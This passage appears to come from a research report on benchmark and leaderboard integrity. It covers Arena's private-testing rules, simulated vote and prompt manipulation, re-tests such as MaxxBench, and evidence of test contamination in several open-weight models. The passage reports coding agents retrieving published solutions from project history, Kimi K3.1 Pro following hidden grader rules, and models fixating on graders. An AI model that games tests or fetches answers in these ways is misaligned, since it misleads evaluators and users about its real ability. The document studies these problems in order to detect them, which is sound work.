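Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, goes further in addressing the problem that Maverick exposed. A developer may have a model ranked shortly before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also release the model publicly within two weeks of the score's appearance and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days.

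Private testing continues. Arena shows the developer the results, and the developer can withdraw an unreleased model before the test is complete. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and does not require anyone to publish the scores of rejected ones, so leaderboard readers still do not learn how many versions a developer tried. The audit had recommended both a limit, such as three variants at a time, and publication of the rejected variants' scores.

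Instead, Arena relies on new votes. If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, its score remains "preliminary" until enough visitors have voted since the release. Hays and colleagues agree that private testing gives no advantage from luck if the public ranking uses only new votes. However, Arena has not said in its policy that it discards the private ones. In 2025, it proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes. If Arena pools those with 3,000 private votes, about 60% of the original excess in the score would remain. An excess of 13 points would fall to about eight and continue to shrink as more people voted.

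In its 2026 policy, Arena omits the commitment to share all votes and promises only "a fraction of the data". Arena says it reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores, but reweighting cannot update a retired model's score because the model gets no new votes. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of Arena's policy, limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models". That wording may exclude models that groups make by tuning someone else's open weights.

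Arena now has much more money at stake in its rules on private variants. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that its paid evaluations reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has a conflict of interest because its customers include developers on the leaderboard, and a strict limit on private variants could lose Arena business. However, none of the evidence above shows that a paying customer received a higher score.

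### Manipulated votes, entries and prompts

Developers or their supporters could also try to manipulate a leaderboard directly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated three methods on about 100,000 stored Arena votes covering 55 models: casting dishonest votes, adding entries chosen to help a particular model, and using prompts that favour it. Each method raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination of entries and prompts raised one by 45.

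The researchers did not try any of this on the live site, for ethical reasons, and they do not show that any developer has done it. The number of manipulated votes or prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. The main text board has more than 5 million votes, so the same change there would take about 50 times as many manipulated votes or prompts. Smaller boards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the stored data, so they are more exposed.

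Dishonest voting is also harder in practice than in the simulation, because the main results assume that the manipulator can identify the anonymous models. Manipulation through prompts is harder to police than dishonest voting, because someone can vote honestly every time while choosing a skewed mix of questions.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest verified accounts, limits on similar entries and equal weight for different groups of prompts. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. Under this formula, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

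## What happens when ranked models face new questions

Researchers can find out how much of a score depends on a test's particular questions by writing new questions of the same kind and running the same models again. Studies from around 2019 found little overfitting in image classifiers and Kaggle competitions. In 2026, two open-weight models lost 13 and 16 percentage points when researchers altered a set of familiar coding tasks. These results are compatible because the tests differed in size, secrecy and how researchers made the new questions.

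### How a re-test works

A re-test should change only the questions. Researchers collect new ones from the same kinds of source, by the same procedure, and run the same models on them with the same harness. Open weights make this easier, because anyone who keeps the files can run an identical model years later, whereas a developer can change or withdraw a closed one. The change in a model's score then has three parts:

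old score − new score = extra difficulty of the new questions + advantage specific to the old questions + chance

Contamination and adaptive overfitting both give models an advantage on the old questions that doesn't carry over to new ones. If every model's score drops by a similar amount, the simplest explanation is that the new questions are harder. If one model's score drops much more than the rest, or it now ranks below a model it used to outscore, its old score may have depended on those particular questions.

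However, harder questions can also make some models' scores fall more than others', even if no model had seen the old questions. If the new questions halved every model's odds of success, a model that scored 95% would fall to 90.5%, and one that scored 75% would fall to 60%. Their order would not change, so a change of order is usually better evidence that a model had seen the old questions, unless the two models were so close that chance could have swapped them.

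A model whose training ended before the old questions were published makes a good control, because it cannot have memorised them. If the control scores four points lower on the new questions, and a newer model with a similar score on the old questions drops twelve, about eight points of the newer model's drop need an explanation other than harder questions.

### Kaggle's public and final rankings

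Kaggle competitions have a built-in re-test. Entrants receive a test set without its answers and submit predictions for all of it. Kaggle randomly splits the set into public and private parts and doesn't tell entrants which examples are in which. Until the deadline, the leaderboard shows only scores on the public part. Kaggle then reveals the private scores, which decide the winner. Because the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance.

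*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) uses data from 120 of these competitions. It focuses on the 34 that ranked entries by accuracy, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and stayed close to equal. The exception was a robotics contest whose organisers confirmed that the public and private test data were not a clean random split.

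Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, who have usually adapted most to the public scores. When Roelofs and colleagues examined only the top 10% of submissions, two more competitions showed noticeable gaps between public and private scores. One used brain recordings from seven people, and the other had only 90 public examples. The gaps in other competitions were small. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, the top entries' public scores were about one point higher than their private scores. In a speech recognition contest, the private scores were higher by about the same amount.

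The one-point gap in the insurance contest is small but unlikely to be chance. The top entries were right about 55% of the time, on 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples, so the gap's standard error is only about 0.24 points. Across the largest competitions, Roelofs and colleagues generally found more gaps of this kind than random splitting would produce. The gaps were least likely to be chance among the top submissions and most consistent with chance among teams' first attempts, as adaptive overfitting would predict. The effect was typically less than one point of accuracy, which could decide a close contest but would not make the scores misleading in general.

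*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, found that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

A small private test can still reorder the leaders. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a similar check on a leaderboard for search engines, with 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The entry that ranked first on the public queries ranked third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the scoring rule. With so few private queries, the drop could be due to the winner's curse rather than overfitting.

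### New photographs and new school mathematics

Re-testing an ordinary benchmark takes more work because nobody has kept part of it private. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled images. Roelofs and colleagues, whose team included Recht, say the result showed that both benchmarks still supported progress after years of intensive use. In other words, better results on the old images were still a sign of better classifiers.

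Researchers have suggested several reasons why years of reuse did so little damage. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that entrants in the Kaggle competitions found it easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially. The tests were also large, which leaves less random variation to exploit. The review by Bertran and colleagues includes another explanation, that competing models make similar mistakes.

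Similarity between models helps because only questions on which they disagree can separate their scores. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 80% and take a 500-question test. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 32% of the questions, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.5 points. If they disagree on only 8%, the standard error is 1.3 points. A developer who keeps the higher scorer gains about half as much from luck in the second case.

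Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models with GSM1k, a set of newly written questions designed to match the school mathematics in GSM8K. A model that does worse on GSM1k may have seen GSM8K questions in training, but the lower score alone is only indirect evidence of that.

A score that doesn't fall on new questions can also mislead. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied methods for removing the effect of memorised answers from a score. They show that a model's average can match that of an uncontaminated model even when it does too well on some questions and too badly on others. Differences can also cancel out in a re-test. If memorised answers add four points to the old score and the new questions are four points easier, the two scores will match. Hou and colleagues also point out that new test sets are expensive and can leak once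 published.

### DeepSWE's design

To try to prevent leaks, the data company Datacurve commissioned 113 new tasks for its coding benchmark, DeepSWE. The tasks cover 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. Many earlier coding benchmarks took their tasks from changes programmers had already made to public software, so the solutions were online. According to Epoch AI, nobody has added DeepSWE's solutions to the original projects, and agents work without internet access. Every model uses the same agent software and attempts each task four times. An attempt counts as a failure if it times out or runs out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once.

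AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), an account of a talk by Datacurve engineer James Shi, explains other design choices. The people who write the tasks often maintain the software used in them. The instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in the rival benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, but the reference solutions average 668 lines, about five times as long. The grading programs check what the finished code does and accept any internal design that works. A test copied from an existing solution might instead require a function name that the instructions never mention.

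These precautions mainly address material that predates DeepSWE's release. Datacurve has since made the tasks and reference solutions available, so later models could have trained on them. Developers could also train models specifically to do well on the benchmark. Datacurve itself builds training data for coding, and it created DeepSWE partly to measure whether such data improves a model.

### MaxxBench and its replication

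In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which alters 89 DeepSWE tasks. They changed a requirement or the starting code in each task and updated the reference solution and tests to match. One change requires lowercase file names. Lo and Lo found that such small changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, repeated the comparison with two Chinese open-weight models. They ran both sets of tasks with the same harness, attempting each original task four times and each altered task twice. Each score is the share of attempts that succeeded.

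| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 82% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 81% |

Chance is unlikely to explain falls this large. If every attempt were independent, each fall would have a standard error of about four points. The real error may be larger, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The 2.5-point difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance. Kimi stayed ahead on the altered tasks, although its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

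Qin and colleagues conclude that leading models may overfit to specific benchmarks. This suspicion is reasonable, particularly because they also found signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro recalls hidden grading rules from a different benchmark. But the MaxxBench scores alone fit another explanation equally well.

### Whether the altered tasks were harder

An extra requirement gives an agent another way to fail. If each alteration added one step that an agent completed about 81–82% of the time, regardless of the rest of the task, both models' scores would fall by roughly the amounts in the table, even if neither model had seen DeepSWE before. Memorisation could also produce two similar falls, but only if it had helped both models to a similar degree.

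Agents often miss requirements. In the attempts Shi's team examined, Anthropic's Claude models left out part of a multi-part request about two times in three. For example, a model might support only one of two requested ways of calling a function. OpenAI's GPT models were the least likely to miss a requirement. In a comparison of closed models on MaxxBench, a GPT model might therefore fall less than a Claude model simply because it follows instructions more closely. Qin and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their replication does not show whether closed ones are less affected.

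A better experiment would also alter tasks that no model could have seen. An organiser could write 100 new tasks, make a second version of each with the same kind of small change, and test the models on both. If scores were also about 18% lower on the altered versions, the changes would be making the tasks harder. If scores barely fell, familiarity with DeepSWE would be the more likely cause of the original drop. Models trained before DeepSWE came out could be a further control.

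Human engineers could check the difficulty of altered tasks directly. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, a second engineer verified every rewritten instruction by solving the task from the text alone. This shows that a task is possible and its instructions are complete. To show that an altered task is no harder than the original, an organiser would also have to compare how long engineers take on each version and how often they succeed.

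The cause of these failures may matter less to someone who wants to use the model than to someone judging whether its developer trained for the benchmark. Real projects have unusual rules about file names and formats, so an agent that fails one task in three because of such details is less useful than its DeepSWE score suggests.

### Repaired tests and closed models

Corrections to a benchmark can change its scores too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks, after 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work. The leading agents now solve up to 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. Repairing a faulty task can raise scores, because a correct solution no longer fails. The new version also blocks agents from fetching published solutions, which can lower scores.

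Blocking that shortcut would affect some models more than others. Shi reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried, successfully or not, to recover the solution from a project's stored history in 25% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Google's Gemini models and none for the GPT models. A Claude model's score could therefore drop more than a GPT model's on a repaired test, even if neither had seen the solutions in training. DeepSWE now deletes the later history before an agent starts work.

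Cognition, the coding company that makes the model SWE-2, has published scores for several closed models on two versions of its own benchmark. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the new version as harder by design, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
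| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

A harder test would produce most of this pattern. The two leaders kept their places, and the gap between first-placed Opus and Muse Wonder grew from 7.6 points to 21.2. SWE-2 is the exception, falling from third to last of the six. Cognition may have developed it with tasks like those in version 1.1, or it may be worse at large changes to software. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the new version changed the size and type of the tasks as well as the individual questions.

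These figures also suggest that the problem seen on MaxxBench is not limited to open-weight models. Cognition's table covers mostly closed models, and five of the six lost more than ten points when the tasks changed.

### Giving every model the same preparation

A model that leads because it was trained for a benchmark usually keeps its lead when re-tested in the same format. Suppose model A has trained on thousands of coding exercises and model B on none, and they score 70% and 60%. A fresh set of similar questions would confirm A's lead but not show its cause.

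Giving two models the same extra training, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, can show how much of the difference between their scores came from preparation. A model that has already practiced a lot gains little from more training, while one that hasn't practiced may gain a lot. If model A rises to 71% and model B to 70%, nearly all of the original difference came from preparation.

The more useful comparison depends on how the reader plans to use the model. A company that will use a model as released should look at the 70% and 60% scores, provided its own work resembles the test. A company that will train an open-weight model further on its own data should care more about the scores after equal preparation, because it can supply the missing practice itself.

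The same method could have helped with the dispute over Motif 3 in South Korea. An organiser with access to all four teams' weights could have given each model the same practice tasks, then measured how much of Motif's 16-point lead over LG remained. Equal preparation requires access to the weights, or at least the developer's help. It is also much more expensive for agents that work through long tasks than for models that answer multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested base models on short questions, so the effect they found may be larger or smaller for agents.

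### Why the 2019 and 2026 results differ

The Kaggle study and the MaxxBench replication measured different things under very different conditions.

| | Kaggle competitions | MaxxBench replication |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the old questions | Secret | Published |
| New questions | A random part of the same test set | Edited versions of the old tasks |
| Size of the old test | 3,171 to 530,455 public examples in the four busiest accuracy contests | 89 tasks |
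| Typical change in score | Less than one point | Falls of 13.3 and 15.8 points |

Kaggle entrants could learn about the hidden answers only through their scores, so the study tested little besides adaptive overfitting. Public questions can also leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites such leaks and flawed tests as the company's reasons for dropping that benchmark. The Kaggle result is therefore reassuring about reusing a secret test, but it provides little evidence about public ones.

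The tasks also differ in how many things a model must get right. An image classifier gives one label per picture, and a new picture needs the same kind of label. A coding agent may have to satisfy a dozen requirements, and missing any of them can fail the whole task. A small edit to a coding task can therefore lower scores more than a new photograph would, even for a model with no special knowledge of the benchmark.

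Kaggle entrants and companies launching language models also have opposite incentives. Kaggle entrants knew that the private score would decide the winner, so overfitting to the public one could only hurt them. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team that did so anyway, in a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth. A company launching a language model usually faces no such correction, because the public benchmark score is the one customers and the press see. The low overfitting on Kaggle, where a hidden test decides the prize, may therefore not extend to developers who gain from the public score itself.

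## Finding test questions in model weights and training data

A lower score on new questions does not prove that a model had seen the old ones, so researchers can also look for the old questions in the model's output or, if the developer has published it, in the training data. In 2025 and 2026 they found most of some test sets in certain open-weight models and very little in others. The evidence ranges in strength from a model predicting a question suspiciously well to a copy of the question in its training data.

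### Unusually low loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text of T tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the actual tokens:

loss = −( log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(T) ) / T

Models tend to have a low loss on text they saw often in training. Anyone with the weights can calculate this loss. But simple or formulaic text also has a low loss, so the figure means little without a comparison.

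CoDeC, a method from 2025, measures the probability a model gives a test item, first on its own and then after several other items from the same benchmark. The added items normally raise the probability, because they show the model the benchmark's style and format. If the model has memorised the test item, they add little and can disrupt its recall. CoDeC therefore flags an item if the added items lower its probability.

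*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used CoDeC to audit five small models. The table shows the share of items CoDeC flagged in GSM8K and in MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K with altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% | 0% |
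| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2% | 34.9% | 0% |
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8% | 78.1% | 0% |

Pythia's training data predate both benchmarks, so its results suggest how often CoDeC flags an item wrongly. Some of the 14.9% may still reflect real exposure, because competition problems can be online for years before someone collects them into a benchmark. A flagged item may also be legitimate training material. Most of the roughly 7,000 GSM8K problems in this study must come from the part published for training, because the official test has only 1,319.

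The last column shows how CoDeC can miss memorised text. Senatorov and colleagues kept the GSM8K word problems but redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and changed the solutions to match. CoDeC then flagged nothing, even though a model that had memorised GSM8K would still have the word problems memorised. The new definitions probably made the preceding examples useful to the model again.

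Hou and colleagues found that when they sampled many answers to a question a model had memorised, the answers stayed close to a single text, while answers to other questions varied more. This similarity can signal a leak, but a very easy question could produce the same pattern without one.

### Completing truncated questions

A more demanding test gives a model the first part of a question and checks whether it can write the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases. Its continuation contained the correct answer in 53.6% of cases, even though it had seen only part of the question. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

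To check whether Qwen was just better at guessing how mathematics questions end, Wu and colleagues tested both models on the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen2.5. Neither model completed any of the 100 questions, and their continuations contained the right answer only 2% and 1% of the time. The table shows the share of questions each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text.

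| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models completed a fifth and an eighth of the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none of the 2025 questions. We would expect this pattern if the older questions had leaked.

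False positives become more likely as the prompt gets longer. Given the first 80% of each LiveMathBench question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B each completed 5% of the questions, presumably because the last few words are often predictable. That is still far below Qwen's 65.8% on MATH-500. False negatives are harder to estimate. The test may miss a model that learned an answer from a reworded copy, or that memorized a solution but not the exact wording of the question.

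These results don't show how many points Qwen gained on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen was better than Llama at newly generated arithmetic, so part of its lead in mathematics is real.

### Random rewards and memorised answers

The leak also cast doubt on research into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards some of its answers. Several studies had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly with very few labelled examples. Some found that it improved even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Llama gained little or nothing from the same methods.

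Wu and colleagues considered two explanations, that Qwen was recalling leaked answers or that it was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped. To tell these apart, they wrote a program called RandomCalculation that generates new arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and validated it on 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

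They also explain how a random reward can bring out a memorised answer. The training method normally keeps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one between 0.8 and 1.2, and corrects it if it moves outside that range. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the corrections in each direction roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit applies, and on average the corrections raise the token's probability. Random rewards therefore make a model more likely to write what it was already likely to write, which on MATH-500 often included the memorised answer.

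The same mechanism would also favour answers the model was confident about because it could solve the problem. The RandomCalculation results count against skill as the explanation, but besides being new, those problems have no words and many have answers of ten or more digits, so even a capable model would be unsure of them. New word problems of the same difficulty as MATH-500 would have been a better control. Part of Qwen's apparent gain also came from learning the expected answer format, because the official chat template had lowered its starting score.

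Later work mostly supports the link with memorisation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and did not find it in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on the update limits, arguing that with random rewards they mainly change how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. It also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and test problems are so similar. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) concludes that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems. Wu and colleagues recommend testing such methods on new questions and on several families of models.

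### Base models that recite test items

The best evidence from a model's output is a complete test item that appears nowhere in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for such items in four base models from Chinese companies, using 20 public benchmarks. The usual prompt for a base model contains a few solved examples and then one test question, and the software stops the model after its answer. Qin and colleagues removed the stopping rules so that the models continued to a fixed length. Base models then tend to write another question in the same format, either a new one or one they have memorised.

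The researchers counted an item only if the model wrote the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For programming tasks, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution in full, so a different program that worked did not count.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Tencent Hy3-preview-Base | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Base | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
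|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in their original order, with the published solutions and a misspelling of "example" as "examble". In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions matched completely. Guessing cannot explain these matches, and the order suggests that the training data included the test file or a copy of it. It does not show whether anyone at Baidu knew. The differences between the four companies show that leaks on this scale are not typical of Chinese developers.

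Even this strict rule produces false positives. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it in training. All four models "recited" 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, but the researchers say these matches are not evidence of a leak.

The method can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval questions with more checks. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions, but only 6.1% counted as recited because its solutions did not match the newer reference programs. The method works best on base models, because models tuned for conversation usually stop after answering, but many developers publish only the tuned version.

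### How much to subtract for recited items

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's score with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four. Xiaomi's model fell from 80.01 to 75.03. DeepSeek's model lost 1.47 points and Tencent's lost 1.31. Over a third of each of these two losses came from the false matches on WinoGrande.

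Marking recited items wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them without memorising the answer. A more general correction is:

corrected score = A + L × c

Here A is the score with recited items marked wrong, L is the percentage of items recited, and c is the share of those items that the model would have solved anyway. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's A is 14.2 and its L is 85.4, so its estimated score is 14.2% if c is zero and 91.1% if c is 0.9. The other three models recited nothing from this test and scored between 88.4% and 95.8%, which makes 0.9 much more plausible than zero.

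The published figures also show how ERNIE did on the items it did not recite.

| Benchmark | Original score | Recited items marked wrong | Score on unrecited items | Original scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (six items) | 76.4–98.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% | 88.4–95.8% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86.5% | 71.7–85.3% |
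| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | about 50% | 47.5–50.9% |

GPQA-Main provides the best evidence that memorised questions raised a score. In the ordinary test, ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the questions it had recited but only 50% of the others, which is close to its rivals' scores on the whole test. Reciting a question still did not guarantee that ERNIE would answer it correctly.

Leaving out the recited items, instead of marking them wrong, gives ERNIE an average of about 84.2 and keeps it in first place. This correction is probably too small, because the model may have memorised items it never recited. Its score without the leak probably lies between 68.55 and 84.2, a range that includes the averages of all three rivals. The recitations therefore make ERNIE's first place unreliable, but they don't show that it is the worst of the four.

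To check a correction properly, researchers need to compare the contaminated model with a clean version of the same model, question by question. Hou and colleagues did this with Llama-2 by deliberately training contaminated versions. They found that a crude correction can look accurate when the clean model is weak. The clean Llama-2 never solved nearly a quarter of the GSM8K questions, so marking those questions wrong happens to give the right result. The error is much larger for strong models on easy questions, as with ERNIE on OpenBookQA.

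### Hidden grading rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Models tuned to work as agents may reveal leaked material in their reasoning. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades each command-line task with tests that the agent cannot see. Developers may be able to see these tests, because the organisers host the dataset and evaluation software online.

In a technical report of 3 November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research examined two models from Moonshot. Qin and colleagues recount that Kimi K3.1 Pro treated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while its predecessor, K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the rule.

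Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. An AI judge checked whether each model stated a hidden rule that was not in the instructions or anything it had read while working. K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on one. If both models were equally prone to this, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. In a second version, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing its instructions. K3.1 Pro then stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six.

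The second version probably includes more guesses, because a model that has to list instructions may invent plausible ones. K3's six tasks roughly indicate how often guesses or judge errors occur, unless K3 had also seen some of the tests. The difference between the models is still large.

The rules probably entered the model during later training. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a further trained version of K3, and Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot could have included Terminal-Bench tasks, or bought training tasks that someone had copied from the benchmark. The experiments cannot show which, if either, happened.

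Artificial Analysis measured a 54-point rise on this benchmark from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and the hidden rules that K3.1 Pro stated in its reasoning could explain only part of it. If the model had failed every attempt in which it stated a hidden rule, its score would be at most about 23 points lower. More of the rise could come from recall that does not show in the reasoning.

### Whether the rules could be guessed

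One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify the range of each voice. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. On its own, this is weak evidence of a leak, because music textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. The books differ by a note or two, but a model that had learned the ranges from one book could state all four together.

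The model's answer to another task, about measuring radioactivity in food, is harder to explain as a guess. The model considered an extra correction that it judged physically sensible, but left it out because it misread its instructions as forbidding it. Its answer still fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. A guess based on textbook physics would more likely have included the correction.

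The edited tasks are also better evidence than the vocal ranges. An agent that merely assumed a convention should drop it when the instructions specify a different one. But agents sometimes overlook instructions for other reasons, so a full test would measure how often K3 and other models ignore the same edits.

A model that has never seen a benchmark could also learn what graders usually check. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 1,700 training tasks from the data company Surge AI. Experts wrote 700 of them in the style of Terminal-Bench, with hidden checks on the final result. Training on such tasks rewards a model for anticipating unstated requirements. This would be benchmark-directed training rather than contamination.

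K3 already showed an unusual focus on graders. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, an analysis of 2,544 runs on biology tasks, reports that K3 often referred to a "grader", even where none existed, and tried at length to infer what the test's writer wanted. Yet K3 stated a hidden Terminal-Bench rule on only one of 63 tasks. A focus on graders alone therefore doesn't explain K3.1 Pro's results, although more practice could have improved its guesses. Researchers could settle the question by asking K3.1 Pro about arbitrary details of the hidden tests, such as an unusual file name or numerical tolerance, that general practice would not reveal.

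### Searching published training data

Finding a test question in a model's training data proves that the model was exposed to it, without relying on the model's behaviour. Few developers of open-weight models publish their training data, but the Olmo project does. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of text used to train Olmo 3, including all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the general training data.

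Researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported results on that benchmark and has since corrected the error. The researchers warn that it would be unfair to call Olmo unusually contaminated, since they could find the copies only because its developers had been so open.

Searching for exact text produces few false positives but misses reworded test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, retrieved the training examples closest to each test item, and had an AI model judge the pairs. A pair counted as a match if the training example posed the same task or a more general one, or supplied the key idea for solving it. By this definition, the training data contained matches for every task in MBPP, a set of short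 Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

The researchers checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled themselves. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces matches in which one task was a special case of the other, and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At a 5.5% error rate, comparing a test item with 100 unrelated examples would almost always produce at least one false match. The researchers therefore had a stronger model re-check the accepted pairs. About a quarter of the CodeForces problems still had no match after hundreds of comparisons, so few false matches can have remained.

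Standard filters would not have caught most of these examples. The most effective filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches. But many matches are ordinary teaching material. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, an exercise that any large collection of Python code will contain. Removing every match would also remove much of what a model needs to learn programming.

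### Training on reworded test items

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on reworded questions raises scores. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training. MuSR, the third benchmark, consists of reasoning problems set in short stories. The table gives the range of results where they tried several ways of rewording.

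| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded: trained half | Reworded: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
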